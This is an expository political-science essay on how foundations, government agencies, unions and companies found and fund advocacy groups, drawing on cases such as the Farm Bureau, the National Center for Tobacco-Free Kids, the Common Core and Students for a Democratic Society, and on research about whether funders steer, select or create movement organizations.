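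The delegates disagreed about the organization's purpose. Those from the East, South and West mostly wanted an educational body, as the department did, while those from the Midwest wanted one that would improve farmers' business and prices. The constitution they adopted committed the federation to representing farmers' business and economic interests as well as their educational ones, and let the Secretary of Agriculture and the director of extension attend executive meetings without a vote. The delegates chose James Howard, an Iowa farm bureau president, to lead the federation. In 1920 they set a levy of 50 cents for each member of a county bureau, and the federation's income that year was $137,344.

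So the department created a constituency, which then created a national lobby on its own terms. The department still had close ties to the lobby, since the federation's secretary and assistant secretary had both supervised county agents. But the department later had to set limits. In April 1921 True and Howard signed an agreement that county agents would not organize farm bureaus, solicit members or collect dues, things some agents had been doing.

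### A foundation that wanted a policy moved

Congress usually can't cut a private foundation's budget, but US law bars private foundations from direct or mass lobbying campaigns on specific legislation, apart from laws that affect foundations themselves. Goss and Berry's *Foundations and Their Interests* describes how foundations can still fund advocacy groups, pay for policy research and try to shape public opinion. It also points to growing evidence that donors create organizations to carry out their own agendas. In 1968, for example, a Ford Foundation grant launched the Mexican American Legal Defense and Educational Fund, which brought civil rights cases.

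The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health philanthropy in Princeton, New Jersey, started the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids after five years of work on tobacco. *BJS Tobacco Report 7/2013* (2013), a draft history prepared for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), describes that work. Steve Schroeder became the foundation's president in 1990 and committed it to reducing drug use and especially smoking, where it had little experience. In January 1992 its trustees approved $5 million for research on which policies reduced smoking. In 1993 they approved $10 million to support state coalitions, many of which worked out of the American Cancer Society or similar charities.

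These programs served the purpose of a planning grant. By the mid-1990s the foundation had allies in many states and a list of policies it wanted. *The Tobacco Campaigns* (Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, 2011) lists these policies as higher cigarette taxes, smoke-free indoor air laws, access to treatment and federal regulation of tobacco. The foundation lacked a national body to supply those allies with strategy and to answer the industry's Tobacco Institute. In January 1996 it authorized $20 million to establish one.

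That February, Education Week (1996) reported that the foundation and the American Cancer Society would spend $30 million over five years and that the center would open in June. William Novelli, who had co-founded the public relations firm Porter Novelli, was already speaking for it. Since the center had no members and had not yet opened, its backers must have chosen him themselves. A 1996 story in the Chronicle of Philanthropy put the total at $33 million and named the Annie E. Casey, Everett, Conrad N. Hilton and Henry J. Kaiser Family foundations among the other contributors. If that total included the $20 million, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation supplied about 60 percent.

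Accounts differ on how much of the initiative came from the foundation. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Campaigning Against Tobacco*, it joined the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association, the American Medical Association and others in launching the center. According to Open Philanthropy's draft, the foundation recruited the existing organizations to take part. The health charities had worked against smoking for decades, and some of their staff may well have wanted a national center before 1996. But the foundation's grant determined when the center opened and at what size.

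The center's leaders made their own decisions about tactics. Its vice president worked with state attorneys general to negotiate a settlement with the tobacco companies, and by many accounts the White House used the center as its representative in the talks. Many tobacco-control activists opposed any negotiation and criticized the center for taking part. The draft history does not record whether anyone at the foundation approved the decision to take part in advance, though its staff almost certainly knew about it.

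The foundation kept funding the center. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tobacco Road Block* (2005) reports that the foundation gave it $50 million in 1999, the largest grant the foundation had ever made to one organization. A third grant, of $14 million, ran until 2007 and brought the total to $84 million. In 2013 the foundation and the center, by then renamed the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, began another three-year project together (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, 2013).

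### Associations and unions as founders

The American Cancer Society probably helped to start another organization in its own field because it wanted an ally that could specialize. The society also funded research and served patients, so it couldn't spend all its time opposing the Tobacco Institute, and some of its donors might have disliked a public fight. A separate center could work almost entirely on opposing the institute, and the society could still endorse its positions.

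Unions have founded groups for a similar reason, since a bill looks less like a union demand if other people are asking for it too. The AFL-CIO and the United Auto Workers backed the National Council of Senior Citizens, which began in 1961 and campaigned for what became Medicare. Many of its activists were retired union members, so the unions were partly mobilizing their own people through a separate organization.

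A company may start a group because it wants customers. The Great Northern Railway was the main promoter of the Better Farming Association of North Dakota, which began work in 1911 and raised more than $52,000 in a year from counties, railroads, banks, millers and other businesses. Three of its 21 directors and two of its five executive committee members came from Minneapolis. After a few years its backers decided that the work should be public, and the state agricultural college took it over.

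### Building a field instead of a group

Some patrons want a set of organizations that deal with one another, which sociologists call a field. Forest certification is the best-known example in the research on foundations. Independent auditors inspect how a forest is managed, and timber from forests that meet the standard can carry a label. The main standard-setting body, the Forest Stewardship Council, held its founding assembly in Toronto in 1993, after several years of discussion among timber users, traders and environmental groups.

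The sociologist Tim Bartley argued in *How Foundations Shape Social Movements* (2007) that scholars had focused on what foundations do to individual groups and neglected how they build fields. In his account, several American foundations coordinated their grants to make wood certification viable and drew a range of environmental groups into supporting it. Disruptive protest helped by giving retailers a reason to want the label that the foundations had helped make available. The Rainforest Action Network picketed Home Depot stores over old-growth timber, and in 1999 the company promised to give preference to certified wood.

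The patrons here mainly decided which approach to forests would get steady money. They did not invent the idea of certification, and no single board drew up the plan. Groups could still campaign for government regulation or a boycott of tropical timber, but much of the funding, and many of their potential partners, had gone into certification.

Stokes's *How Can Foundations Change Public Policy* shows more clearly how patrons and leaders can divide the work in such a case. The Energy Foundation, which started in 1991, studied where American energy policy was made and concluded that much of it came from state legislatures and utility commissions. It then funded a network of national experts and state groups, including grassroots ones, and brought them together regularly. It had already decided to promote renewable energy and efficiency, but it left the choice of policy open. In California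 the groups argued over tax credits, charges on electricity bills, voluntary purchases of clean power and a new idea, the renewable portfolio standard, which requires utilities to buy a set share of their electricity from renewable sources. The idea spread from the network, and most states now have such targets.

The foundation's chief executive, Eric Heitz, told Stokes, "We don't pretend we can tell grantees what to do." Foundation executives often say this, but here the grantees' long disagreement is some evidence that it is true.

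### The Common Core

The Common Core, a set of shared school standards in English and mathematics, shows what can happen when a patron pays for nearly all of a project but the project lacks public support. Gene Wilhoit, who led the national association of state school chiefs, and David Coleman, an advocate of common standards, brought the idea to Bill and Melinda Gates in 2008 and asked them to fund it, Lyndsey Layton reported in the *Washington Post* in 2014. The Gates Foundation spent more than $200 million on developing the standards and on grants to teachers' unions, business groups and think tanks, many of which then promoted the standards.

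The standards came out in June 2010, and within about two years 45 states had adopted them. State boards of education made many of these decisions with little public argument. In a 2013 Phi Delta Kappa/Gallup poll, 62 percent of Americans said they had never heard of the Common Core. Opposition then grew quickly, and in 2014 Indiana became the first state to drop the standards.

In *More Than Patrons* (2016), the political scientist Sarah Reckhow argued that education foundations had gone beyond the role Walker gave to patrons by promoting particular policies themselves, and that their top-down approach had helped provoke a backlash. A century earlier, farmers in Binghamton had been similarly, though more mildly, suspicious of Barron's office. The extension officials could put farmers in charge before expanding, whereas the sponsors of the Common Core had won over most states before many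 parents knew about it.

Foundation money was only one cause of the anger. The Obama administration had given states that adopted common standards an advantage in a competition for federal grants, which made the standards look like a federal program to many conservatives. New tests also upset parents and teachers on the left. It's hard to tell how much of the anger would have remained if the same standards had come from a movement of parents, but opponents certainly used Gates's role as an argument.

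### Telling a founded group from an adopted one

A group that a patron founded can look identical to one that a patron adopted after five years have passed. Four pieces of evidence help to tell them apart: the dates of the first grant and of incorporation, the source of the plan, the choice of leader, and the patron's share of the first year's budget. This evidence leads to different conclusions for three of the organizations above.

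| Evidence | Chemung County Farm Bureau | American Farm Bureau Federation | National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Patrons paid for an agent from April 1912; farmers formed an association in August 1913 | State federations already existed when delegates adopted a constitution in November 1919 | First grant in January 1996, opening planned for June |
| Plan | A railroad manager, using the department's model | State farm bureau leaders, who went beyond the department's draft | The foundation, with existing health charities |
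| Leader | An agent with a commission from the department | A farm bureau president whom delegates elected | In place before the center opened |
| Early money | $4,600 from patrons, none recorded from farmers | A levy of 50 cents per member | About 60 percent of the pledges from one foundation |

The dates of a group's first grants and its incorporation are easy to check. American private foundations list their grants in annual tax returns, and a charity's application for tax exemption is a public document that names its first directors and gives a projected budget. But a grant made before incorporation doesn't prove that the patron had the idea, because organizers often need money to hire a lawyer. Parents who meet in a church hall, for example, might win a small planning grant in the spring and incorporate in the summer. A grant made after incorporation doesn't prove independence either,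 because a foundation officer may have spent the previous year urging the parents to organize.

Taken alone, the patron's share of the budget is the weakest evidence that the patron started the group, because a single donor often pays for most of a new group's first year, whoever thought of it. The share is more useful for ruling out a patron as the founder. If members or many small donors paid most of the costs from the beginning, a patron probably did not create the group, even if one later became its largest funder.

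The plan and the leader reveal more but are harder to trace. Board minutes, letters and early memos may show who proposed the group and to whom. If the foundation wrote the job description and then advertised for a director, it founded the group. If the director arrived with a proposal that she was also showing to other funders, the foundation adopted her project, even if it paid for everything. Many cases fall in between. Cullen arrived in Washington with a plan for a demonstration farm and left with a plan for a county agent, so it would be hard to name a sole author of the result.

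A group's account of itself is a poor substitute for these records. *Farm Bureau reaches 90, going strong*, an article in the California Farm Bureau's newspaper, Ag Alert, calls the bureau a grassroots organization in which policymaking begins at the county level. This may well describe how members set policy, but a reader could easily mistake it for an account of who organized them.

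## What happens to a group after its founding grant

When the foundation's two-year grant to the water group runs out, the director still has salaries to pay. She can ask the foundation for more, look for another patron, or try to run the group on members' dues. Most of the groups that began with a patron's money and survived to 1980 were still receiving money from patrons, though not necessarily from the same one.

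### Who was still paying

Walker's questionnaire covered both the money a group started with and the money it had at the time of the survey, so he could compare the two for each type of patron. The correlation was .44 for individual donors, .43 for foundations, .37 for government agencies and .21 for other associations.

The statistic is Kendall's tau-b, which compares pairs of groups. A pair counts as evidence that early and later foundation money go together if one group had such money both at the start and in 1980 and the other had it at neither time. A pair counts as evidence against this if one group had foundation money only at the start and the other had it only in 1980. Tau-b subtracts the number of pairs against from the number of pairs for, then divides by a figure that allows for the many pairs in which both groups gave the same answer. A result of 0 means that early money doesn't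 predict later money. A result of 1 means that every group that started with foundation money still had it in 1980, and no other group did.

Walker did not print the table behind the .43 correlation, but his other figures nearly determine it. About 95 groups had started with foundation money, and about 94 more began receiving it later. For the correlation across some 540 groups to be .43, about 69 of the original 95 must still have been getting foundation money in 1980. That is 73 percent, compared with 21 percent of the groups that started without it. The same arithmetic suggests that about 71 percent of the groups that began with individual gifts still received them, and nearly 90 percent of those that began with government money still received some. The government correlation is lower mainly because agencies also supported about 30 percent of the groups they had not helped to start. These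 estimates assume that the groups Walker listed as getting maintenance support were getting it in 1980.

Walker concluded that groups tend to keep some financial tie to their sponsors for as long as they exist. His figures support a weaker claim, because they track types of patron rather than individual patrons. If the Ford Foundation started a group and the Carnegie Corporation later took over the funding, the group would count as having kept its foundation money. The correlations also don't account for amounts, so a founder who now gives $500 a year counts as much as one who pays the group's rent.

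A lasting tie to a funder does not necessarily mean that a group depends on it. A group that sues polluters may appeal to foundations in its tenth year for the same reasons as in its first, and it might manage without them. However, the survey missed any group that closed when it lost its only funder. Counting such groups would have lowered the share that kept their funding but strengthened the evidence of dependence. Looking at what happened to particular groups when the money stopped is more informative.

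### The autoworkers and the student left

Walker's main example is Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), the best-known organization of the student left in the 1960s. It began as the student branch of the League for Industrial Democracy, a small socialist group funded mostly by private gifts. According to Capital Research Center's *Students for a Democratic Society and the Birth of the New Left*, the United Auto Workers gave SDS $10,000 in 1960, which let it hire Al Haber as a full-time organizer.

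In 1963 Tom Hayden, the president of SDS, heard that the United Auto Workers might pay for student work on economic issues and wrote to the union's leader, Walter Reuther. The union gave $5,000, and SDS set up the Economic Research and Action Project to organize poor people in northern cities. The students included "Economic" in the name partly to please the union. But Hayden and others were already looking for a way to bring the methods of southern civil rights organizers north, so the union did not have to persuade them to do this work.

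In Walker's account, the union's grants became SDS's main source of income and paid for its community organizing and much of its publishing. In the late 1960s factions fought for control, and SDS turned from a broad student movement into "a kind of revolutionary vanguard". The union then ended its grants, and the staff and central office collapsed almost immediately. The remnants split into warring factions and finally into the Weathermen, who funded themselves mainly by robbing banks.

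Even if all of this is right, the infighting and the turn to revolution came before the union left and caused it to leave. At most, the loss of the grants ended an organization that was already breaking up.

Even that is open to doubt. Walker does not say when the last grant arrived, but Capital Research Center, a conservative group, lists the union among the large donors only through 1965. It also cites an estimate by J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, that most of the money at the peak in 1968 and 1969 came from small donors. Hoover would have been glad to expose a rich sponsor, so he had little reason to invent this. The estimate also fits the accounts for the last four months of 1965, when SDS took in $24,600, more than $20,000 of it in contributions. That October, senators and the attorney general attacked its plans to oppose the draft, and gifts then arrived at about $250 a day.

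The national office was also cheap to run because it paid its staff $12.50 a week and housed them together in one apartment. If the union did stop paying around 1965, SDS kept growing for about three years without the union's money. In the fall of 1968, 106 of Princeton's 851 freshmen applied to join in their first week on campus.

SDS had already separated from its parent, the League, by then. The League took tax-deductible gifts and so had to stay out of most political action. In a fundraising letter, SDS (1965) gave this as the reason for separating and said it was creating a new foundation to take deductible gifts for education and legal defense. SDS described the separation as a proposal that still needed a vote, although officers of both organizations had signed an agreement two weeks earlier. Taxes were only part of the reason, since a member of the League's board had publicly accused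 the students of not holding communists to the standards they applied to the United States. The League was by then giving about $3,500 a year, which SDS easily replaced.

SDS split at its national convention in June 1969. Truthout's *The FBI and the Shattering of Students for a Democratic Society* explains the split differently from Walker, pointing to the Bureau's informants and its efforts to turn the factions against each other. The Bureau planned, for example, to mail the writings of one communist faction, the Revolutionary Union, to addresses listed in a publication of its rival, Progressive Labor. It is hard to know how much this contributed, because the two factions already had plenty to fight about. But the FBI's interference, like the gifts from small donors, makes the union's money look less important.

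The withdrawal probably mattered most to the community projects. Unemployed people in Chicago or Newark could not pay an organizer, and students mostly gave money to oppose the war. In the project's first few months, SDS spent almost $1,000 to keep one organizer in Chicago. Walker may therefore be right about the part of SDS that the union paid for, but wrong to treat that part as the whole organization.

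### The student association and the CIA

The National Student Association, a federation of college student governments, ran into trouble when its members found out who its patron was, not because the patron left in protest. The Central Intelligence Agency did not create the association, but it began paying for its international work in the early 1950s, when the U.S. government wanted an American organization to compete with Soviet-backed student groups.

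Sen reported in 1967, in *CIA Controls NSA*, that the CIA had often supplied half of the association's annual budget of $815,000, which both the government and the association acknowledged. Eugene Groves, the association's president, said the share had at one point reached 91 percent, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Ties With CIA Got NSA Deferments*. Groves also said that the CIA had protected the association from Senator Joseph McCarthy and helped some people avoid the draft, but that "the power lay (at CIA headquarters) in Langley." Sen reported that the agency helped choose some of the association's officers.

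By the mid-1960s, many incoming officers of the National Student Association disliked its arrangement with the CIA and were trying to end it. According to *Who We Are*, a history by the association's successor, the United States Student Association, the CIA's funding had fallen to very little by late 1966. Michael Wood, a former staff member, then told a magazine reporter about the arrangement, and Ramparts published the story as *National Student Association and The CIA* (1967). Because most of the funding had already stopped, the crisis that followed was mainly one of trust.

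At the association's annual congress that August, the 1,200 delegates from 334 colleges seemed more concerned about the future of the association than about the war, civil rights or drugs, according to the press report *Repairing an Image* (1967). About 25 members of SDS also came, to campaign for the association's dissolution. One of them, Jones, wrote in *What Happened at the NSA Congress* (1967) that the CIA connection was a logical extension of the role the association had been playing anyway.

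The association went on for another eleven years and then merged with a student lobby to form the United States Student Association. The secret did so much harm because student governments thought the association belonged to them. But their membership may also explain why it lasted, because when the CIA's money stopped, the association still had hundreds of colleges that had joined for their own reasons.

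### Staff without members

Many advocacy groups have nobody who could feel betrayed in this way. In 1973 the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued that American movements were coming to rely on professional movement organizations. These organizations have a full-time staff that does the work, get most of their money from outside the aggrieved group, and have members who are few or mainly names on a mailing list. The staff speaks for people it may seldom meet. McCarthy and Zald later used the term "conscience constituents" for supporters who pay for a cause without benefiting from it themselves. A foundation in another city that pays for the water campaign is one, and so is a retired teacher who sends the campaign $25.

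Common Cause and Public Citizen were early examples of "groups without members," as Andrews and Edwards note. The name is slightly misleading, because both had many contributors, though most did little besides give money. Research on recruitment supports this distinction between giving money and taking part, because mailings and media appeals tend to produce weaker kinds of membership than personal contact does. Walker's 1991 book uses "member" even more loosely, to include organizations. Of the Washington groups it covered, 39 percent had only organizations as members, 32 percent had only individuals, and the rest had both.

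A grant makes it easier for a group to do without participants. With $60,000 from the foundation, the water group's director could hire an engineer, who would finish a report on lead pipes by June, or an organizer, who might recruit twenty reliable volunteers in two years. Either could be the better choice, but the engineer's work is easier to describe in a renewal application. A director who relied on dues would have more reason to hire the organizer.

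Critics of professional groups feared that paid staff would come to care more about their careers and organizations than about the cause. The social scientists Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued that formal organizations undermined the disruption that gave poor people most of their leverage. But Suzanne Staggenborg found that professional staff in local abortion-rights groups, while making the groups more formal and more inclined to use conventional tactics, also helped them survive threats and increased members' participation. So staff do not inevitably replace members. The outcome may depend on whether the director's job includes finding members work to do.

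### The decline of the federations

The political scientist Theda Skocpol argued in *Diminished Democracy* (2003) that from the nineteenth century until the 1960s, the typical large American association was a federation. Local chapters met regularly, sent delegates to state conventions and paid dues that supported a national office. The American Legion, the PTA and the big fraternal lodges all worked roughly like this. A clerk might belong to the same chapter as a banker and, if he was popular, lead it. Members learned to run a meeting and keep accounts, and national leaders had to travel and persuade them.

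After the 1960s, the educated people who had once led these federations turned to professionally managed groups with a Washington office and no chapters. Skocpol gives several causes besides patrons. Many of the old federations had excluded Black people, and most were for one sex only, which put off younger people after the civil rights and women's movements. Educated women also had careers to pursue. Direct mail and television let groups reach supporters without chapters, and a larger congressional staff gave lobbyists more people to talk to. Foundation grants were another reason leaders no longer needed 200,000 people to pay dues.

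The change may be smaller than Skocpol suggests. *Replacing Members with Managers* (2011) examined national peace, women's and human rights organizations over several decades and did not find that groups without members had pushed out groups with them. Both kinds had grown together. This answers the claim that membership groups were disappearing, but not Skocpol's main complaint, which is about chapters, because a group whose members only write checks still counts as a membership group.

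Patrons do not always prefer staff to members. The Department of Agriculture helped build the Farm Bureau, which was a membership federation of the old type. An agency that wants votes in Congress has a use for members that a foundation may not have, because the law keeps foundations out of most direct lobbying.

### Who gets heard

Walker thought patrons had made American politics more representative. If all patronage disappeared, he wrote, only two kinds of groups would be left: unstable protest groups that lasted as long as their supporters stayed angry, and secure associations for small, close-knit trades and communities that could fund themselves. His critics reply that patrons decide who is heard, and that the leaders of patron-backed groups answer to their funders instead of the people they claim to represent.

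Much of this disagreement is about what to compare a patron-backed group with. Walker compares it with no group at all, while Skocpol compares it with a federation that elects its leaders. Young children and people with severe mental disabilities cannot form a federation, so Walker's comparison is fairer for them. It is less clearly the fairer one for women or veterans, who built some of the largest federations in American history. For the poor, history supports Walker's comparison up to a point, since their groups have rarely lasted on members' dues.

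Patrons may have widened the system, but not very far. Kay Lehman Schlozman, Sidney Verba and Henry Brady counted the organizations active in Washington politics for *The Unheavenly Chorus* (2012). After decades of foundation and government support for advocacy, about half represented business in some form, and fewer than one in a hundred represented the poor. Their count includes corporations with their own lobbyists, which Walker's survey left out, so the two are not directly comparable. The poor might also have had even fewer groups without patrons, which these figures cannot show. Andrews and Edwards report that advocacy by the poor is much less common than advocacy by better-off people across the advanced industrial democracies, so American foundations cannot be the main cause of the gap.

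For *Affirmative Advocacy* (2007), Dara Strolovitch surveyed 286 national organizations that represented women, racial minorities or people with low incomes. They were considerably less active on issues that affected a disadvantaged part of their constituency than on issues that affected an advantaged part. A women's group would tend to put more effort into affirmative action in higher education than into welfare, even though welfare mattered to at least as many women. Leaders often described the concerns of better-off members as shared by everyone and the concerns of worse-off members as narrow.

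Strolovitch's comparison of issues is strong evidence that a group does not necessarily represent everyone it claims to speak for, which weakens Walker's case. It is weaker evidence against patrons in particular. The people who respond to recruitment appeals are usually the more privileged supporters of a cause, so a group funded entirely by dues would tend to favor their concerns too. A foundation that cared about welfare could correct this bias by paying for work that members would not fund, but the comparison does not show whether foundations do this often enough to matter.

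Matt Grossmann's *The Not-So-Special Interests* (2012) compares the number of advocacy organizations that speak for different constituencies with survey data on the people in those constituencies. The constituencies with many groups and large staffs tended to be those whose members voted, joined local associations and took an interest in politics. Their size and wealth mattered less. This counts against Walker's view that patrons largely determine which groups exist, and also against critics who believe that funders choose who gets a voice. It does not rule out the influence of patrons, because they may prefer to back constituencies that are already active, and because Grossmann counted organizations without tracing who started them. Poor people vote and join associations less than others do, so the same pattern would tend to leave them with less representation.

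The response to Donald Trump's 2016 election also suggests that people can organize on a large scale without patrons in the lead. Many new and existing groups joined a self-described resistance. Berry and Goss (2018), in *Donors for democracy*, expected foundations and major donors to be prominent in it, since Trump opposed much of what they funded. They found that patrons had not played a central role, though a sizable minority had spoken out, given money or built coalitions. This fits Truman's idea that disturbances lead people to organize. However, the study covers only the first phase of the movement, and most groups have a harder time later, when the anger has faded but they still have expenses.

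The most direct evidence on whether groups share their patrons' views comes from Walker's survey, in which he asked whether each group wanted more, less or about the same amount of government regulation and social services. Among groups with government money, 46 percent wanted more and 23 percent wanted less. Among groups without it, 21 percent wanted more and 62 percent wanted less. The correlation between government money and wanting more was .32 overall. It remained positive within each of the four types of group, so it does not simply reflect a difference between trade associations and everyone else. For citizen groups it was .21, from 55 replies, which is too few to rule out chance.

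Walker took this as strong circumstantial evidence that agencies are unlikely to sponsor groups that do not share their politics. But the groups may also have come to favor bigger government after they began to depend on its grants, and a survey taken at a single moment would give the same results in either case.

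## Founding a group compared with steering an existing one

The ambiguity in Walker's result on government money also affects studies of channeling, and it gets worse when the patron started the group.

The best-known version of the channeling hypothesis concerns Black civil rights organizations. In 1986 the sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert compared newspaper reports of movement events with funding data. According to *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin, they found that outside money followed protest. Funders favored moderate, professionally run organizations, especially after the mid-1960s, and gave less after 1973, when disruption had declined. Jenkins and Eckert concluded that the money had channeled the movement's organizations in a more moderate direction, but they did not think funders had simply bought the movement off.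 Some grants went to known militants, apparently to support them, and the money did not seem to distract activists from the Black Power agenda.

This argument needs a movement that existed before its funders, because only the early protests show what activists did without foundation money.

The channeling argument also covers groups founded with funders' money. Koubek (2018), in *When Did They Protest?*, quotes a 1998 definition by Jenkins in which foundations respond to popular mobilization by paying professional organizers to launch new advocacy groups. This definition assumes that people have already mobilized. Koubek also notes that the meaning of "channeling" changed. Jenkins's 1998 account emphasized greater mobilization and success, while a 2005 article by Brulle and Jenkins emphasized moderate and routine forms of action. Two researchers can therefore agree that funding "channeled"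 a movement but disagree about whether the movement became quieter.

The lecture notes also summarize work by Herbert Haines, who found that funding for Black organizations, including moderate ones, rose between 1950 and 1970. He thought the radicals' militancy had increased this funding. But if funders give most when protest is near its peak, protest will probably decline after the grants arrive whatever the grants do, so the timing alone doesn't establish that the grants caused the decline.

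### Three routes to the same mix

Funders can change a movement's mix of tactics in three ways. In steering, grants change what an existing group does. In selection, the funder supports only groups that already suit it, and some of the others shrink or close. In creation, the funder starts new groups that suit it, by choosing the plan, the director and the first board.

Suppose a movement has six groups that protest and six that lobby. A funder that prefers lobbying could use any of these routes:

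| | Protest groups | Lobbying groups | Lobbying share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the funder arrives | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Steering converts 3 protest groups | 3 | 9 | 75% |
| Selection lets 4 protest groups close | 2 | 6 | 75% |
| Creation adds 12 lobbying groups | 6 | 18 | 75% |

Steering, selection and creation can each raise the share of groups that lobby from half to three quarters, so the share alone doesn't show which happened. The number of groups does differ. Steering leaves 12 groups, three of which protest, while selection leaves eight, with two protesting, and creation leaves 24, with six protesting. A critic who complains that the funder took protest away would be right about steering and selection, but after creation every group that used to protest still does.

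Founding new groups can still weaken those six. They now compete with 18 lobbying groups for volunteers, staff and reporters' attention, and if half their volunteers leave for paid jobs, there will be less protest from the same number of groups. But the effect Haines described could help both sides of the movement, since officials worried about the protesters may be more willing to meet the lobbyists. The table also counts all groups equally, although one lobbying group with forty employees might do more than the other 17 together.

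If a movement had no groups and a funder created 12 lobbying groups, lobbying would make up 100 percent of the movement, but there would be no earlier share to compare that with. As with the foundation's water group, calling this channeling requires guessing what groups would have formed without the funder.

Most large funders probably use all three routes. In Jenkins's account, foundations paid for new organizations and for permanent staff positions in existing ones. According to the lecture notes, foundations also preferred moderates. Separating the routes is still useful because each leaves different evidence.

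### Tactics before and after a grant

A researcher finds steering by comparing what a group did before and after its grant. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Warping Effects of Philanthropy*, the political scientist Megan Ming Francis describes how grants from the Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation, gradually shifted the focus of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) from fighting racial violence to education. The NAACP was well established by then, so its earlier agenda can be compared with its later one. The grants changed its goals more than its tactics, but this is as clear an example of steering as one could expect to find.

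Even here, the money may not have been the only cause. Southern senators had blocked the NAACP's anti-lynching bill in 1922, so its leaders had their own reason to look for a campaign they could win. A comparison with similar groups that got no grant would help show how much the money mattered. If funded groups went from ten protests a year to four while unfunded groups went from ten to five, the grants could account for only about one of the six lost protests.

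Koubek's study of Romani activism in the Czech Republic is a useful check because it begins before the European Union became the main funder. He recorded activists' public claims and actions in two national newspapers in 1992, 1997, 2002, 2007 and 2012. EU money for the Roma minority grew greatly over this period, with funding under one program rising from about €2,000 in 1995 to €4.5 million in 2000.

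The grants do not appear to have stopped the Romani organizations from protesting. Koubek found that these organizations hadn't protested before the money arrived either, while informal grassroots groups protested both before and after. Evidence from 2012 alone could suggest otherwise, because six of nine announced counter-demonstrations did not take place that year despite continuing anti-Roma riots, and local organizations held festivals of tolerance and roundtables with officials instead. The activists' language did change, during a period when official policy was moving from human rights toward unemployment and social exclusion.

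So steering does not explain why these organizations avoided protest, although it may explain some of the change in how they talked. The comparison is imperfect because other foreign donors had been active in the country before the EU became dominant. Newspapers miss a lot, but they are more likely to miss a quiet meeting than a march, so the absence of protest is probably real. Grants also don't always push groups toward moderation. Koubek cites research by Ondřej Císař on other Czech activists, in which those who depended on foreign funding were often more assertive than those who relied on domestic support.

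### Closures and founding dates

Evidence for selection has to come partly from groups that the funder turned down. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the Ford Foundation's grants in the late 1960s tended to go to established organizations that worked in education and the law. That shows a preference, but if the groups that Ford passed over did equally well on small donations, its choices made some moderate organizations richer without closing any militant ones.

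A researcher would want a list of all applicants, including the rejected ones, and the date each one closed. Suppose four of six rejected protest groups closed within five years, but only one of six rejected lobbying groups did. This would suggest that protest groups depended more on the funder, though they may also have been more fragile for other reasons, such as arrests or quarrels. Good evidence on selection is scarce, partly because foundations publish their grants but rarely their refusals.

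If funders create groups, the effect should be visible in when groups formed. *Interorganizational Influences on the Founding of African American Organizations, 1955-1985* (Minkoff, 1995) used a directory of associations to trace 214 national Black organizations. Only 15 were protest groups, while 156 did advocacy, often combined with services, and 43 provided services alone. Most of the growth in advocacy came after 1970, when civil rights protest had passed its peak.

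She counted how many groups of each type formed each year and compared the numbers with total giving by American foundations and companies shortly before. Each extra billion dollars, in 1982 prices, was associated with about 56 percent more advocacy foundings and 39 percent more service foundings, but made no detectable difference to protest foundings. This is roughly what we would expect if funders were creating groups, because their money would add moderate groups without changing the number of new protest groups.

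Those percentages are less certain than they look. With so few protest groups, the data are compatible with anything from a 37 percent fall in protest foundings to a 41 percent rise for each extra billion in giving. Minkoff measured all foundation and corporate giving, whereas Jenkins and Eckert found that funding for civil rights organizations fell after 1973. When she also allowed for education, protest and the number of existing groups, the increase in advocacy foundings shrank to about 33 percent and could plausibly be due to chance. In the simpler analysis, a hundred more protest events went with 27 percent more advocacy foundings two years later, but in the fuller one the relationship was negative. She had only 31 years of data, and several of her measures rose together.

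Minkoff's results also suggest that a patron's new groups may partly replace groups that other people would have started. In her fuller estimate, a dozen additional advocacy groups would roughly halve the rate at which further ones formed. If this applied to the example, a funder that created 12 lobbying groups would have added fewer than 12 in the long run. The effect is uncertain for the same reasons as the others, but it makes the number of groups a patron founds an unreliable measure of its influence.

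Founding dates also don't show whose idea a group was, so the letters and job descriptions are still needed to tell a founded group from an adopted one.

### Looking at the whole movement

A history of one organization can reveal how funders steered it but will usually miss the new groups they founded elsewhere. Meyer and Imig (1993), in *Political Opportunity and the Rise and Decline of Interest Group Sectors*, argued that scholars should study all the groups that pursue a common agenda, partly because groups form alliances and compete for the same members and patrons. They describe how President Kennedy, other politicians and funders tried to move civil rights activists into less disruptive work such as voter registration. In their account, these new opportunities helped split the movement into a camp that worked within political institutions and one that kept protesting. A historian who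 followed only the first camp would have concluded that funders had tamed the movement, while one who followed only the second would have concluded that they had failed to influence it.

Some funding doesn't fit any of the three routes. Elkind's *How Foundations' Field-Building Helped the Reproductive Health Movement* analyzes 8,103 grants that five large foundations made between 1990 and 2005. Some of the grants that helped the movement went to recipients outside it. Foundations also brokered contacts and helped activists get access to the United Nations before its 1994 population conference. Such support can affect which part of a movement succeeds without changing a group's tactics, closing a rival or starting a new organization.

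### Why a founded group may need no pressure

A funder that wants to steer a protest group has to maintain its influence over it. A parents' group that gave up picketing to get a grant may start again when the money runs out, since it still has its members and they know how to picket. A group that has lobbied since it was founded has no earlier protest work to resume.

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe proposed an explanation for this kind of persistence in 1965. In *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (2010), he writes that the history of a type of organization determines some aspects of its present structure. He gave three reasons why an old structure might last. It may still be the best way to do the job, the people inside may have developed interests and beliefs that protect it, or the organization may face no competition that would force it to change.

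All three could apply to the foundation's water group. Suppose the foundation hires a former legislative aide as director and puts two lawyers on the board. The director hires people who can read a budget, and they raise money from donors who like careful reports. Five years later, the city council rejects the group's bill, and someone suggests a sit-in. The director has no volunteers to call, the lawyers worry about the group's charitable status, and the staff believe, probably correctly, that a sit-in would ruin their reputation with the council, which they built by avoiding sit-ins. The foundation doesn't have to intervene to prevent the sit-in, and it has even less need to if the director already shared its outlook when she was hired.

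When a foundation has chosen a group's director, its later restraint is hard to interpret. The foundation can truthfully report that it has never told the group what to do, although its choice of director largely settled the group's tactics. The director, if asked, can truthfully say that she feels no pressure from her funder.

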